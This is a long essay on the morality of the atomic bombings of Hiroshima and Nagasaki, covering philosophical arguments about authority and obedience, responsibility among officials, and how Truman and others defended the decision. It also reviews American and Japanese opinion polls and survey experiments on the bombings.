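The comparison therefore counts against both kinds of attack, and Anscombe, Walzer and Rawls treat it that way. It is also hard to condemn Hiroshima while passing over the fire raid on Tokyo. According to Dissent's *70 Years After Hiroshima* (2015), the political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain asked why people remember atomic and conventional bombing separately. Radiation and the danger of a future nuclear war are good reasons to fear atomic weapons more, but they do not make the deaths in Tokyo easier to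 justify.

### Whether Nagasaki needs a separate verdict

Anscombe held that each attack was murder, whether it came first or second. She added that the United States gave no ultimatum before bombing Nagasaki, though Truman's statement after Hiroshima had threatened further attacks.

Defenders need a separate argument for Nagasaki. If they justify killing civilians as necessary to end the war, they must show that the second attack was still necessary after Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. Ziegler points out that Truman made no new decision before the second attack, so no one in Washington had to ask whether it was still needed.

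The columnist Joseph Alsop, whom Fussell quotes, called the Nagasaki bomb "the trigger to all the developments that led to peace". If he was right, the least-evil argument could apply to both attacks. But there is little evidence that Nagasaki changed anything in Tokyo. Someone who accepts Stimson's reasoning can therefore defend Hiroshima and still condemn Nagasaki, though the reverse would be much harder.

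### Disagreements of fact and of principle

Historians could in theory settle some of these disputes with better evidence, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on what happened.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Would Japan have surrendered soon without the bombs? | Fact | Japanese records and testimony |
| How many people would have died in the meantime? | Fact | Casualty forecasts and death rates across Asia |
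| Did the planners use civilian deaths as a means? | Mostly fact | Committee records, and what counts as intending a death |
| Was unconditional surrender worth a longer war? | Both | What Japan would have accepted, and what its victims were owed |
| May a state kill some innocent people to save more? | Principle | Whether the ban on killing them has exceptions |
| May a president put his own troops ahead of enemy civilians? | Principle | What special duties permit |

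The case for the bombings depends more on historical evidence than the case against them does. A defender has to show both that the bombs saved lives that no acceptable alternative would have saved and that a state may kill innocent people for that purpose. Anscombe's condemnation rests on her principle and on one main historical claim, that the planners meant to destroy a city with its people in it. The records of the Target Committee and the Interim Committee support that claim better than the surviving evidence supports any estimate of the lives the bombs saved.

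## Whether a legitimate decision can be a wrong one

A jury can consider the evidence honestly, follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. The verdict is wrong, but the jury had the right to reach it. Many people similarly think that Truman had the right to decide whether to use the bomb but decided wrongly. This view makes sense only if the right to make a decision does not depend on making it well. If Truman had that right, we must still ask whether it obliged his subordinates to carry out his decision and whether it cleared them of blame for doing so.

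### The right to do wrong

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that people can have a moral right to do things that are morally wrong. One of his examples is a man who wins a lottery fairly, spends the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. He behaves badly, but nobody may take the money from him.

A right to do wrong sounds like a contradiction because "right" has two meanings. A person has a liberty to do something if he has no duty to refrain from it. He has a claim-right to do it if others have a duty not to interfere. Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes on Waldron's article, uses this distinction to show how such a right is possible. The lottery winner has the claim-right but not the liberty.

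Pomona College also separates Waldron's modest claim, that rights to do wrong can exist, from his bolder one, that they must exist given the nature of rights. Waldron thought that rights protect choices that matter in a person's life, and that a right to make only the correct choice would protect very little. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disagrees, arguing that people can still make morally significant choices when all their options are permissible, because some permissible actions are better than others.

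Truman's case needs only the modest claim, which resolves just part of it. Waldron shows that "he had the right to decide" and "he decided wrongly" can both be true, but he was writing about individuals running their own lives. Truman's right was a power of office, which let him give orders that changed what other people had to do, and presidents are not given command of the armed forces to express their personalities. A private right to make bad choices also does not include killing strangers. The jury is therefore a better comparison than the lottery winner for working out how far an official's right extends.

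### Estlund on honest mistakes

In his 2007 article *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, David Estlund asked whether soldiers must obey orders to fight when their country is wrong to be at war. He began with a jailer named Jason, who has watched a fair trial and knows that the jury convicted an innocent man. Jason could look the other way while the man escapes a 20-year sentence, but Estlund thinks he should not. In a second version, the prisoner is guilty of embezzling $1,000, and any sentence above five years is indefensible. Estlund thinks Jason should keep holding him even after the fifth year, when the man ought to be free.

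The trial makes the difference. Estlund asks readers to replace it with a vote on whom citizens would like to see in prison. Everyone has one vote, including the accused, so the procedure is perfectly fair, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty. Jason can no longer say that other people have dealt with the question of guilt, which Estlund writes "is not being looked after anywhere."

He believes that public argument in a democracy can do for a soldier what the trial does for Jason. If the government makes an honest mistake, the people its soldiers kill are still wronged, but the wrong belongs to those who gave the order. In Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, he restated the argument for a narrower set of cases. Five of the conditions in the two articles matter most for the bomb:

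1. **Lawful source.** The order comes from someone with legitimate authority.
2. **Honest procedure.** The decision comes from a process that tries in good faith to act justly and has a publicly recognisable tendency to succeed. For Estlund this requires democracy and vigorous public debate.
3. **Range of error.** The order is just, or close to it, if the facts are as the authority states them, and its statement of the facts is not too unreasonable given the evidence.
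4. **Objection.** Where there is a duty to contest a mistaken order, the subordinate does so before obeying.
5. **Full information.** The authority has weighed any important arguments or evidence that the subordinate has.

Subordinates have to judge for themselves whether the conditions hold. Estlund gives them some warning signs, including severe limits on public debate, official deception and a large imbalance of power in favour of those who want war. He accepts that all real politics has some of these faults, and that their presence alone does not release a soldier from his duty. He also rejects the Nazi officials' excuse at Nuremberg that they were following orders, because he thinks orders can excuse someone only if they come from the right kind of source.

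### The bomber crew, the general and the physicist

Estlund does not discuss Hiroshima, but his conditions can be applied to three people who helped destroy it: a member of the bomber's crew, a physicist at Los Alamos, and General Handy, who signed the strike directive.

The crew and Handy had orders from a lawful source, since Congress had declared war and the chain of command ran up to the president. The physicist was in a different position, because most scientists at Los Alamos were civilians who could leave. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist with the British team, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. A physicist who stayed could not claim a soldier's duty to obey, so he had to decide whether to go on helping.

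The procedure behind the order was the same for all three, and it was poor by Estlund's standard. Officials discussed the bomb for months, mostly in good faith, but there was no public debate. Within the government, it is hard to find anyone whose job was to ask whether to attack a city. Groves did not put the question to the Target Committee. Stimson regarded it as a matter for himself, Marshall and the president. The Scientific Panel disclaimed special competence in political and military problems, and Truman inherited the assumption that the bomb would be used. Estlund's remark about a question that nobody is looking after is too harsh here, since Marshall, Stimson and Bard all had moral worries and Bard put his in writing, but their individual worries did not amount to a procedure for considering the question.

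Whether the order fell within the range of error depends largely on which facts the authority stated. The press release that Truman approved called Hiroshima an important army base. If it had been only that, the order would have been an ordinary act of war. But nobody who had read the Target Committee's papers could reasonably have described the target as only a base. An honest statement would have said that Hiroshima was a city with a military headquarters and a very large number of civilians. An order to destroy such a place is close to just only if a state may kill civilians to end a war. Anscombe and Fussell disagreed about whether it may, so Estlund's test cannot settle their dispute.

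The crew had the least opportunity to object. Paul Tibbets, the pilot, had known about the weapon since 1944, but most of his men learned how powerful it was at a briefing on 4 August, two days before the flight. They had good reason to suppose that their superiors had thought the matter through, and the air force had already burned more than sixty cities. Estlund expects less of the lower ranks, who find it harder to tell whether their superiors are acting responsibly. Still, the crew knew they were aiming at a bridge in the middle of a city.

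Handy had fewer excuses. He was acting chief of staff of the Army, and the directive named four cities and put no limit on the number of bombs. He was already exchanging cables with Marshall about it and could have asked whether the president had approved it. The air force commanders had apparently wanted a written order so that the responsibility would lie above them, but on Estlund's account a written order alone cannot shift responsibility.

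The physicist did not know what Truman had considered. Szilard and his colleagues in Chicago sent Truman a petition through official channels, but Groves held it until it was useless, so anyone at Los Alamos who assumed that the president had weighed their arguments was mistaken. Edward Teller declined to circulate an earlier version of the petition there. He wrote to Szilard in July 1945 that the accident of having worked out this dreadful thing should not give scientists a voice in its use. Teller's division of labour resembles Jason's, but it requires the people who make the decision to weigh the scientists' arguments.

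None of the three could therefore rely on the order alone. The crew had the strongest case for doing so, mainly because they could not have known how little their superiors had discussed the question.

### What secrecy took away

The missing public debate has troubled several writers on democracy and nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in effect turned these decisions over to a small group of supposed experts, which he called "guardianship" after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills traced the secrecy and independence of the modern presidency back to the Manhattan Project. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry went furthest in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that the Constitution deliberately spreads the power to make war, so that Congress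 has to declare it and many citizens have to be willing to fight it, and that nuclear weapons remove both checks because a few people can use them to kill millions.

These books are mostly about the decades after 1945, but their complaint also applies to Hiroshima, and it weakens an important part of Estlund's argument. He values public debate because it catches mistakes, an idea he takes partly from Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian. Vitoria warned that a king who examined the causes of war on his own would get them wrong.

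A defender of Truman can answer that no country debates its secret weapons in wartime. Americans had chosen the government and supported the war, and they knew that their air force was bombing cities. They could have argued about the principle of killing civilians in March 1945, after the fire raid on Tokyo. On this view, a debate about the bomb would have added only technical detail.

This is a good defence of Truman's right to decide, but it gives less support to the claim that his decision bound other people's consciences. The public's tolerance of fire raids does not show whether it would have accepted the bomb, and the Franck Report pointed out that Americans opposed using poison gas even to end the war sooner. More importantly, even if the public would have approved, that would not replace actual public scrutiny. Estlund thinks a trial depends on having someone to argue the other side.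 A secret trial with no defence lawyer might convict the right man, but Jason would have much less reason to trust it.

### The people who had no vote

The people of Hiroshima had no part in choosing Truman, and no American institution represented them. Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, explains why this is a problem for any theory that bases authority on democratic equality. Citizens who lose a vote should usually go along with the result, because refusing would treat their own opinions as worth more than everyone else's. Fellow citizens can give one another that reason, but it doesn't give foreigners who had no say any reason to accept a decision that will kill them.

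The jailer comparison also fails here. Renzo (2025) points out in *Fighting Unjust Wars* that the wrongly convicted man is subject to the court that convicted him. If citizens have a duty to accept the decisions of legitimate courts, even mistaken ones, he arguably has a duty to stay in prison, and it comes from the same source as the guard's duty to hold him. Civilians in an enemy country have no such duty, so Truman's decision could not oblige civilians in Hiroshima to accept being killed.

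Estlund can accept all this, because he never says that the victims must consent. He says that they are wronged, and that the authority that gave the order is responsible. If the victims' lack of a vote meant that Truman had no right to decide, no country could have the right to decide on a war of self-defence either, since no population votes on the wars that other countries fight against it. Renzo adds that foreigners benefit when the soldiers of decent states obey, because such states seldom start unjust wars. Christiano doubts this, because he thinks the proper comparison is with a world in which states could command their soldiers only in just wars, and it is not obvious that foreigners would be worse off there.

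Christiano concludes that a soldier can face a real dilemma between what he owes his fellow citizens and what he owes the people he is told to attack. Renzo thinks that the dilemma usually has an answer. He compares an order to a promise to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers. If you find at the last moment that the switch will electrocute the neighbour, your promise was real, but you must break it. If you had known about the neighbour from the start, the promise would not have bound you at all. On his view, a legitimate state that gives an unjust order in good faith creates a real duty to obey. That duty gives way when the subordinate has good grounds for thinking the order seriously unjust and is confident enough about it. An order creates no duty if those who give it know that it is seriously unjust.

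Most of the men who approved the atomic attacks seem to have thought the attacks were justified, so Renzo would probably treat the order as one given in good faith. A crew member's duty would then depend on what he knew about the target and how sure he was that attacking it was wrong. A thoughtful man with many doubts might therefore have to drop the bomb when a more certain man would have to refuse. Estlund objects that the size of the wrong must matter too. If obeying an order would help cause the collapse of civilisation, he writes, nobody should need extra confidence before refusing.

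### Orders that nobody may give

Both men therefore need a limit on what an authority can command. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) argues that neither has found an adequate way to tell which seriously wrong orders are binding.

Some limits on authority are easy to see. Estlund says that Jason, the jailer, may not boil a prisoner in oil, even if the court orders it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that no institution has the authority to order the execution of someone known to be innocent, either. Estlund replies that McMahan must either let the jailer release innocent prisoners too or explain why only death is different. Kutz's *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy* (2025) gives an example much closer to Hiroshima. Even in a just war, he writes, a soldier must refuse an order to shell a position where he knows that civilians are sheltering.

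Estlund's later article does little to defend the crew against Kutz. It defends soldiers who kill enemy soldiers when their own government reasonably believes that the enemy soldiers are part of a grave threat and that only killing them will remove it. The children of Hiroshima threatened nobody, so someone could accept the whole article and still think that the crew should have refused.

The best reply concerns who decides which orders are too monstrous to obey. If subordinates may decide for themselves, a government loses its authority in the gravest emergencies, when an order that looks monstrous is sometimes the one that prevents a disaster. Renzo makes this point against treating orders as void whenever there is some reason to suspect a serious injustice. Such a rule, meant to prevent the harm that obedience can do, ignores the harm caused by refusal. If the defenders of the bombings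 are right about the history, a crew that turned back on 6 August would have left many people in China and the Dutch East Indies to die.

This reply works well against vague doubts but less well where the facts are plain, and the crew knew without an inquiry that civilians lived in the city. After five months of fire raids, many Americans no longer saw the presence of civilians as a reason to hold back. This attitude may reduce the crew's blame, but it could not have given the government more authority.

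If some acts are beyond any authority, the objection applies to Truman as well as his subordinates. A jury has the right to decide whether a defendant is guilty, but if it ordered the bailiff to boil him, nobody would call that a legitimate verdict that happened to be wrong. If Anscombe is right that the bombings were murder, Truman still had the right to decide how to fight Japan, and nobody else had a better claim, but that right did not cover killing the people of a city. On her view, Truman's authority was legitimate, but calling his decision "legitimate but wrong" is too kind. The phrase fits the decision only if governments may sometimes carry out such bombings and Truman misjudged whether this was one of those times.

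### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, argued that a leader can do the right thing and still be guilty of a crime for doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he took the name "dirty hands" for this problem from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Most defenders of the bombings think Truman chose correctly and assume that this clears him, which does not follow if Walzer is right.

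Walzer imagined a politician who wins office promising to end a colonial war, and who has often condemned torture. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the bombs will go off within twenty-four hours. Officials have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are, and the politician orders them to torture the man. Walzer thinks most people would want the politician to give the order and also to believe that he had done something terribly wrong.

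Some philosophers think that a leader who breaks a moral rule for good reasons has made a hard choice well and has nothing to feel guilty about, because moral rules only summarize what usually works best. Walzer replied that people do not treat the rules that way. When they break one, they offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse admits a fault. When Hamlet says that he must be cruel only to be kind, he still admits that he is being cruel. A subtler argument is that leaders should feel guilty because guilt makes them careful. Walzer thought this would defeat itself, since a leader convinced he did no wrong will not go on feeling guilty merely because it is useful.

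Walzer's article does not mention Truman, and by Walzer's later judgment Truman is not an example of the problem. It arises only when a leader commits a crime that he ought to commit, and Walzer came to think that the Americans should have tried negotiating first. The idea matters more to people who defend the bombings. If they are right that the bombs saved more lives than they took, Truman may have been right to use them and still have wronged everyone they killed. Defenders who accept this can no longer claim that a good enough result leaves a leader with nothing to answer for.

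What happened afterward cannot clear Truman of wrongdoing. Walzer wrote that "history has no powers of absolution," partly because outcomes usually have many causes and may owe much to luck. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings, but it had also just lost its hope of Soviet mediation.

It is harder to say what a guilty leader should do about his guilt. Machiavelli offered glory to those who succeed. Max Weber, the German sociologist, expected the leader to suffer inwardly for the rest of his life. Walzer distrusted this answer because the leader decides how much to suffer. He preferred Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who kill for a cause and then accept execution, because it at least makes people think about what penalty would fit the crime. But he admitted that there is hardly ever anyone to punish a head of government.

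### Many hands

Walzer's politician gives the order alone. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, thought this picture misleading, since many officials contribute to most government decisions. He called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that two common responses to it, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person separately.

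*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if his act or omission helped cause it and he acted without ignorance or compulsion. Officials have familiar excuses under both tests. One is that somebody else would have done the same thing. Thompson answers that if this excuses one person, it also excuses each of his possible replacements, so nobody is responsible. Another is "I had no choice", which normally means that the official disliked the choices he had. Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

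By these tests, Handy is still responsible even though another general would have signed. The members of the Scientific Panel have a different problem, because they said they had no special competence but still advised using the bomb, and the people they advised were likely to rely on them.

An adviser can reasonably defend himself by saying that the president was free to ignore him if he offered an opinion that the president could check against others, but this is a poor defence if he supplied the facts. If Wellerstein is right that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base, Stimson bears a good part of the responsibility for that mistake. He briefed Truman on the targets and was well placed to correct him, though Truman is also partly responsible because he could have asked.

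Most of the project's workers, such as the machine operators at Oak Ridge, are in a much better position, because they did not know what they were making. Their ignorance differs from that of the firing squad Walzer describes, in which some members are customarily given blank cartridges so that no man knows whether he fired a fatal shot. The blanks spare the men's feelings, but each of them still chose to join the squad, knowing that there would be an execution.

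Thompson concedes that the harm can be far greater than the sum of everyone's fair share of the blame. To address this in future, he would make particular people responsible for watching how an organisation reaches its decisions and for getting its faults corrected, choosing people who know the organisation well but do not depend on it. Nobody had that job in 1945. The Interim Committee might have done it, but its chairman headed the department that was building the bomb.

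### Truman and Oppenheimer

On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer went to the White House with Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War. Oppenheimer was worried about an arms race and wanted international control of atomic energy. Truman asked him when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman said, "Never." At some point Oppenheimer said something about blood on hands, and the remark annoyed Truman for years.

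Nobody recorded the conversation at the time. The historian Bill Black compared the surviving accounts in *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023).

| Account | What Oppenheimer said | What Truman said |
|---|---|---|
| Truman's memo to Dean Acheson, May 1946 | That his hands had blood on them | No reply given; the memo calls him a "cry baby" scientist |
| David Lilienthal's journal, December 1946, reporting Truman | "I have blood on my hands" | That the blood was on Truman's hands, and "to let me worry about that" |
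| Nuel Davis's biography, 1968 | "I feel we have blood on our hands" | A mild reassurance that things would sort themselves out |
| Acheson in the *New York Times*, 1969 | "I have blood on my hands" | Afterwards, to Acheson: "He didn't set that bomb off. I did" |
| Paul Boyer's history, 1985, from an interview with the physicist Ralph Lapp | That some atomic scientists felt they had blood on their hands | An offer of a handkerchief to wipe them |

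Acheson, then under secretary of state, claimed to have been in the room, but Truman's appointment calendar shows that he was not. He probably heard the story from Truman months later. A coarser version of Acheson's quotation, which spread online in 2023, was translated back into English from French. Black doubts the handkerchief and gives most weight to the two accounts from 1946. Both come from Truman, who enjoyed telling the story. Davis had interviewed Oppenheimer, so his milder version may be closer to how Oppenheimer remembered it.

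Whether Oppenheimer said "I" or "we" matters more than the handkerchief. "I have blood on my hands" is a personal confession, while "we" might have meant only the scientists or might have included Truman. Black suspects that Truman was angry because Oppenheimer, in claiming the guilt, was also claiming the credit. That is a guess about Truman's feelings, though it fits the remark that Acheson reported.

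In the versions where Truman says the blood is on his own hands, his answer reflects the view Thompson rejected, that the person at the top bears all the responsibility and everyone else is blameless. It also overstates what he had done, since he had let an existing plan go ahead. But he was right that the president, not Oppenheimer, had to answer to the country for the bombings. Truman could share Oppenheimer's guilt but could not remove it, because Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the bombs, advised the Target Committee when it met in his office, and signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use them.

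## How Truman answered for the bombings

Truman consistently accepted responsibility for the bombings and often explained his decision, though seldom to anyone who could press him for answers. Accountability also requires other people who can judge a leader's explanation and impose consequences. The public and historians have judged Truman many times, but he never faced a formal inquiry or penalty.

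### The first explanations

On 9 August 1945, Major Paul Linebarger of the Office of War Information, the government's propaganda agency, circulated a memorandum on how to describe the targets. *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (Malloy 2007) reports that it responded to a demand from "high authorities" in the War Department. Linebarger wanted all public statements to identify the targets as military enough to justify attack. He thought this especially necessary because using such a new weapon involved a "moral vulnerability". Truman called Hiroshima a military base on the radio that evening. His earlier drafts already contained the phrase, so he may not have taken it from Linebarger, but the memorandum shows that officials had noticed a moral problem and were treating it as a matter of wording.

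On 8 August, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces wrote to Spaatz, who commanded the force that dropped the bomb. Norstad suggested that photographs showing the aiming point might counter any thought of "wanton, indiscriminate bombing". The photographs would show that the crew had aimed accurately, but at the middle of a city. Spaatz wrote in his diary on 11 August that he had never favoured destroying cities with all their inhabitants, though he did not say so in public.

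Norstad's pictures were taken from the air. On the ground, a little over two hours after the explosion, the newspaper photographer Yoshito Matsushige photographed burned people having transformer oil dabbed on their wounds at Hiroshima's Miyuki Bridge. Most Americans could not see his photographs until *Life* magazine printed them in 1952, after the occupation of Japan ended.

William Laurence of the *New York Times*, the reporter who told Americans most about the bomb, was working for the project that built it. Groves had recruited him in the spring of 1945. Laurence drafted the project's press releases, watched the Trinity test, flew on the Nagasaki mission and won a Pulitzer Prize for his articles. *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story* (Drollette, 2026) describes an effort to co-opt the press and play down the human toll. Laurence gave readers accurate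 and vivid accounts of the physics and the factories, but very little about the people who were bombed.

### News of radiation

The project's leaders knew before the attacks that the bomb would give off dangerous radiation. Burr's collection includes a memorandum of 11 May from Oppenheimer to Farrell, Groves's deputy, on the danger and the precautions needed. No known record shows that anyone told Truman what radiation would do to a city's inhabitants.

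Late in August, Japanese broadcasts reported that people who had seemed to survive were now dying. Groves telephoned a doctor at Oak Ridge, who suggested that the reports were propaganda and that the injuries were ordinary burns. On 5 September the London *Daily Express* published a dispatch from Hiroshima by Wilfred Burchett, an Australian reporter, who described an "atomic plague" killing people with no visible wounds. Farrell, who was in Japan to inspect the damage, disputed such reports at a press conference in Tokyo. On 9 September Groves took journalists to the Trinity site to show them how little radioactivity remained, and Laurence wrote an article that presented the visit as an answer to Japanese claims.

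Radiation left on the ground was easy to confuse with radiation from the explosions. Because the bombs exploded high in the air, the ground in both cities soon became fairly safe to walk on, and Groves was largely right about that. But the explosions had given many people a fatal dose of radiation. Safe ground in New Mexico was no evidence about what had happened to those people, and Farrell had less excuse than most for missing the difference.

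The outright denials did not last. Army doctors confirmed radiation sickness that autumn, and in November Groves told a Senate committee that doctors called it "a very pleasant way to die". But in Japan, MacArthur's censors had suppressed the reports that George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* wrote from Nagasaki in September 1945, and for several years the occupation authorities limited what the Japanese press could print about the bombs.

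### Hersey's article and Stimson's reply

*The New Yorker* devoted its entire issue of 31 August 1946 to "Hiroshima", by the war correspondent John Hersey. He followed six survivors from the moment of the explosion: a clerk, a widow with three children, two doctors, a Methodist minister and a German priest. Hersey described flatly what the bomb had done to each of them, without arguing that the bombing was wrong. The journalist Lesley Blume later found that the magazine's editors had shown the article to Groves before publication, and that he had approved it with small changes.

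According to Burr, the article led some readers to question the bombings, while church groups and a few commentators, notably the editor Norman Cousins, condemned them openly. Conant, who had proposed the target "closely surrounded by workers' houses" at the Interim Committee, worried that such criticism would spread and urged Stimson's circle to answer it.

The public defence of the bombings appeared in *Harper's* in February 1947 under Stimson's name alone. Malloy writes that McGeorge Bundy, who was helping Stimson with his memoirs, "cobbled together" the text from drafts by several insiders. Readers took the article for one elder statesman's recollections, but it was closer to a joint defence by the men who had given the advice. Stimson did hold the views he signed, and former officials often have help with their articles.

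Malloy thinks Stimson's article largely prevented serious discussion of why the Americans had chosen cities. It described the bomb as no less legitimate than any other modern explosive, presented an attack on a populated place as the way to shock Japan into surrender, and stressed the targets' military character. The documents needed to check this account were still secret, so historians relied on interviews, memoirs and official histories. As late as 1966, Feis repeated Stimson's reasons for attacking cities almost unchanged. When Alperovitz reopened the debate, historians argued over whether Truman had wanted to impress Stalin, and again paid little attention to the choice of cities.

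Stimson conceded in his 1948 memoirs, co-written with Bundy, that history might find that the United States had prolonged the war by its delay in stating its position on the emperor. He had not conceded this in his famous article.

### Truman's own account

Truman explained the decision in an off-the-record speech on 15 December 1945, at a dinner of the Gridiron Club, a society of Washington journalists. In the draft that Wellerstein reproduces, he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make", a decision to unleash a destructive force "for the wholesale slaughter of human beings". He said that he and Stimson had weighed it "most prayerfully".

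Wellerstein points out that this account misrepresents how the decision came about. He is more interested in the words "wholesale slaughter", which Truman would hardly have chosen if he had been at ease with the bombings. Truman sent a copy of the speech to his aide Charlie Ross inscribed "in fear and trembling", a biblical phrase that could suggest either dread or devotion to a task. The speech also contradicts his August statement to the country that the target was a military base. His audience of editors and reporters had agreed not to print it.

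Truman publicly defended the bombings for the rest of his life. In February 1958 he told the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow that he had no qualms about using the bomb, and Hiroshima's city council passed a resolution of protest. Truman wrote back that the sacrifice of the two cities had been "urgent and necessary" for the future welfare of both Japan and the Allies, and that the need would never have arisen without Pearl Harbor. In 1963 he told a Chicago columnist that he had no regrets and would do it again in the same circumstances. When a group of survivors visited him in Missouri the following year, he saw them for a few minutes and repeated that the bombs had saved lives on both sides.

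Wallace's diary and the Gridiron draft suggest that Truman did feel regret, at least in 1945. If he had admitted doubt publicly, he would also have been telling bereaved Japanese families that their relatives might have died for nothing, and American veterans that he might have been wrong to spare them. But by insisting in public that he had nothing to regret, he made it hard for anyone to ask what he had known about Hiroshima or why the second bomb had followed so soon.

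### American opinion since 1945

Gallup first asked Americans about the bombings between 10 and 15 August 1945, when the fighting was only just ending. It found that 85 per cent approved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities" (Gallup 2005). Most of those people had heard Truman or the newspapers call Hiroshima a military base, and almost none knew about radiation sickness.

Later pollsters worded the question differently. From 1990, Gallup asked whether people, "looking back", approved of the bombings. Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) and *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) report whether people thought the bombings were justified. YouGov (2016) asked whether "President Truman" had made the right or wrong decision, while YouGov (2020) left out his name. The last column of the table below counts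 only people who took a side.

| Poll | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neither (%) | Support among those taking a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89 |
| Gallup, 1990 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
| Gallup, 1995 | 59 | 35 | 6 | 63 |
| Gallup, 2005 | 57 | 38 | 5 | 60 |
| Pew Research Center, 2015 | 56 | 34 | 10 | 62 |
| YouGov, 2016 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 64 |
| YouGov, 2020 | 39 | 33 | 28 | 54 |
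| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 53 |

Support for the bombings fell from 56 per cent in Pew's 2015 survey to 35 per cent in its 2025 survey, but only the 2025 questionnaire offered "not sure" as an answer. Among people who took a side, support fell by nine points, to slightly below its 1990 level. Opinion has changed since 1945, but less steadily since 1990 than the headline figures suggest.

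Men and women disagree about the bombings more than most other groups do. In 2025, 51 per cent of men called them justified, compared with 20 per cent of women, and 43 per cent of women were not sure. Among adults under 30, 44 per cent thought the bombings unjustified and 27 per cent justified. Although Truman was a Democrat, Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to call the bombings justified.

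In Gallup's 2005 poll, 80 per cent of Americans believed that the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57 per cent approved of using them. At least 18 per cent must therefore have disapproved of the bombings while believing that they saved American lives. These people held something like Anscombe's position, though perhaps for other reasons. Forty-one per cent of Americans believed that the bombs had saved more Japanese lives than they took, and 47 per cent believed the opposite.

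In a 1995 survey, 73 per cent of Americans opposed a formal apology to Japan for the atomic bombings and 20 per cent supported one. Yet half said they would have tried some other way to make Japan surrender.

### Opinion in Japan and elsewhere

In Pew's 2015 survey, 14 per cent of Japanese called the bombings justified and 79 per cent did not. Nishioka (2015), in *70 Years after the Atomic Bombs*, compares this with polls by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, in which the results depend heavily on the question. When NHK asked in 2005 whether the United States had made the right judgement, about 16 per cent of Japanese said it had and 72 per cent said it had not. When it asked in 2015 how people now felt about the bombings, 49 per cent said they still could not forgive them, down from 53 per cent in 2010, and 40 per cent said the bombings could not have been helped. Many Japanese evidently think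 the bombings were unjustified but not unforgivable.

NHK also asked people in four countries in 1995 whether the bombings had been the right choice for the United States at the time.

| Country | Right choice (%) | Wrong choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.3 | 25.7 |
| South Korea | 60.5 | 19.1 |
| Japan | 8.2 | 57.8 |
| Germany | 4.3 | 66.2 |

The South Korean figure shows that people outside the United States also defend the bombings. Japan had ruled Korea for 35 years, and Korea regained its independence because Japan lost the war. But the bombings also killed thousands of Koreans in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of them labourers brought there by force.

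### What Americans would do now

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent a decade testing whether falling approval of the bombings means that Americans now reject such attacks. He and Benjamin Valentino designed a survey experiment that, according to Stanford News (2017), recreated the American situation of 1945 in an imaginary war with Iran.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to choose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers and destroying an Iranian city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange about the experiment, reports that 56 per cent preferred destroying the city when the attack was nuclear. In a separate group, told that conventional bombs would kill just as many people, 67 per cent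 preferred the attack. Using a nuclear weapon therefore lowered support by 11 percentage points, but most people in both groups still chose the attack despite the civilian deaths. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans would put their own troops and war aims first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, who repeated and extended the survey, objected that most Americans say it is wrong to target civilians, and that people answer differently when the questions draw attention to law and ethics. The original survey also forced an unusually stark choice between the invasion and the massacre, and critics of Hiroshima deny that Truman's choice was that simple.

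*What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) revisits a 1945 Roper poll that offered several options instead of a yes or no. Fewer than 5 per cent of Americans then opposed any use of the bomb, 14 per cent wanted a demonstration first, and almost 23 per cent wished the United States had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. When Sagan and Sinclair put the question to 2,000 Americans in June 2024, 36.7 per cent opposed any use, 20.9 per cent wanted a demonstration, and 19.4 per cent would have used the two bombs as Truman did. In a 2015 version, 14.4 per cent had opposed any use.

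Respondents who had opposed any use of the bomb or had wanted a demonstration were then told that Japan was refusing to surrender. Fewer than half of those who had opposed any use now chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government. Of those who had wanted a demonstration, 82 per cent accepted nuclear or conventional attacks on cities once it had failed. By the end, 41.3 per cent of all respondents were willing to drop an atomic bomb on a city, and 51.25 per cent would attack cities with either atomic or conventional weapons. More than a quarter did not know what they would do.

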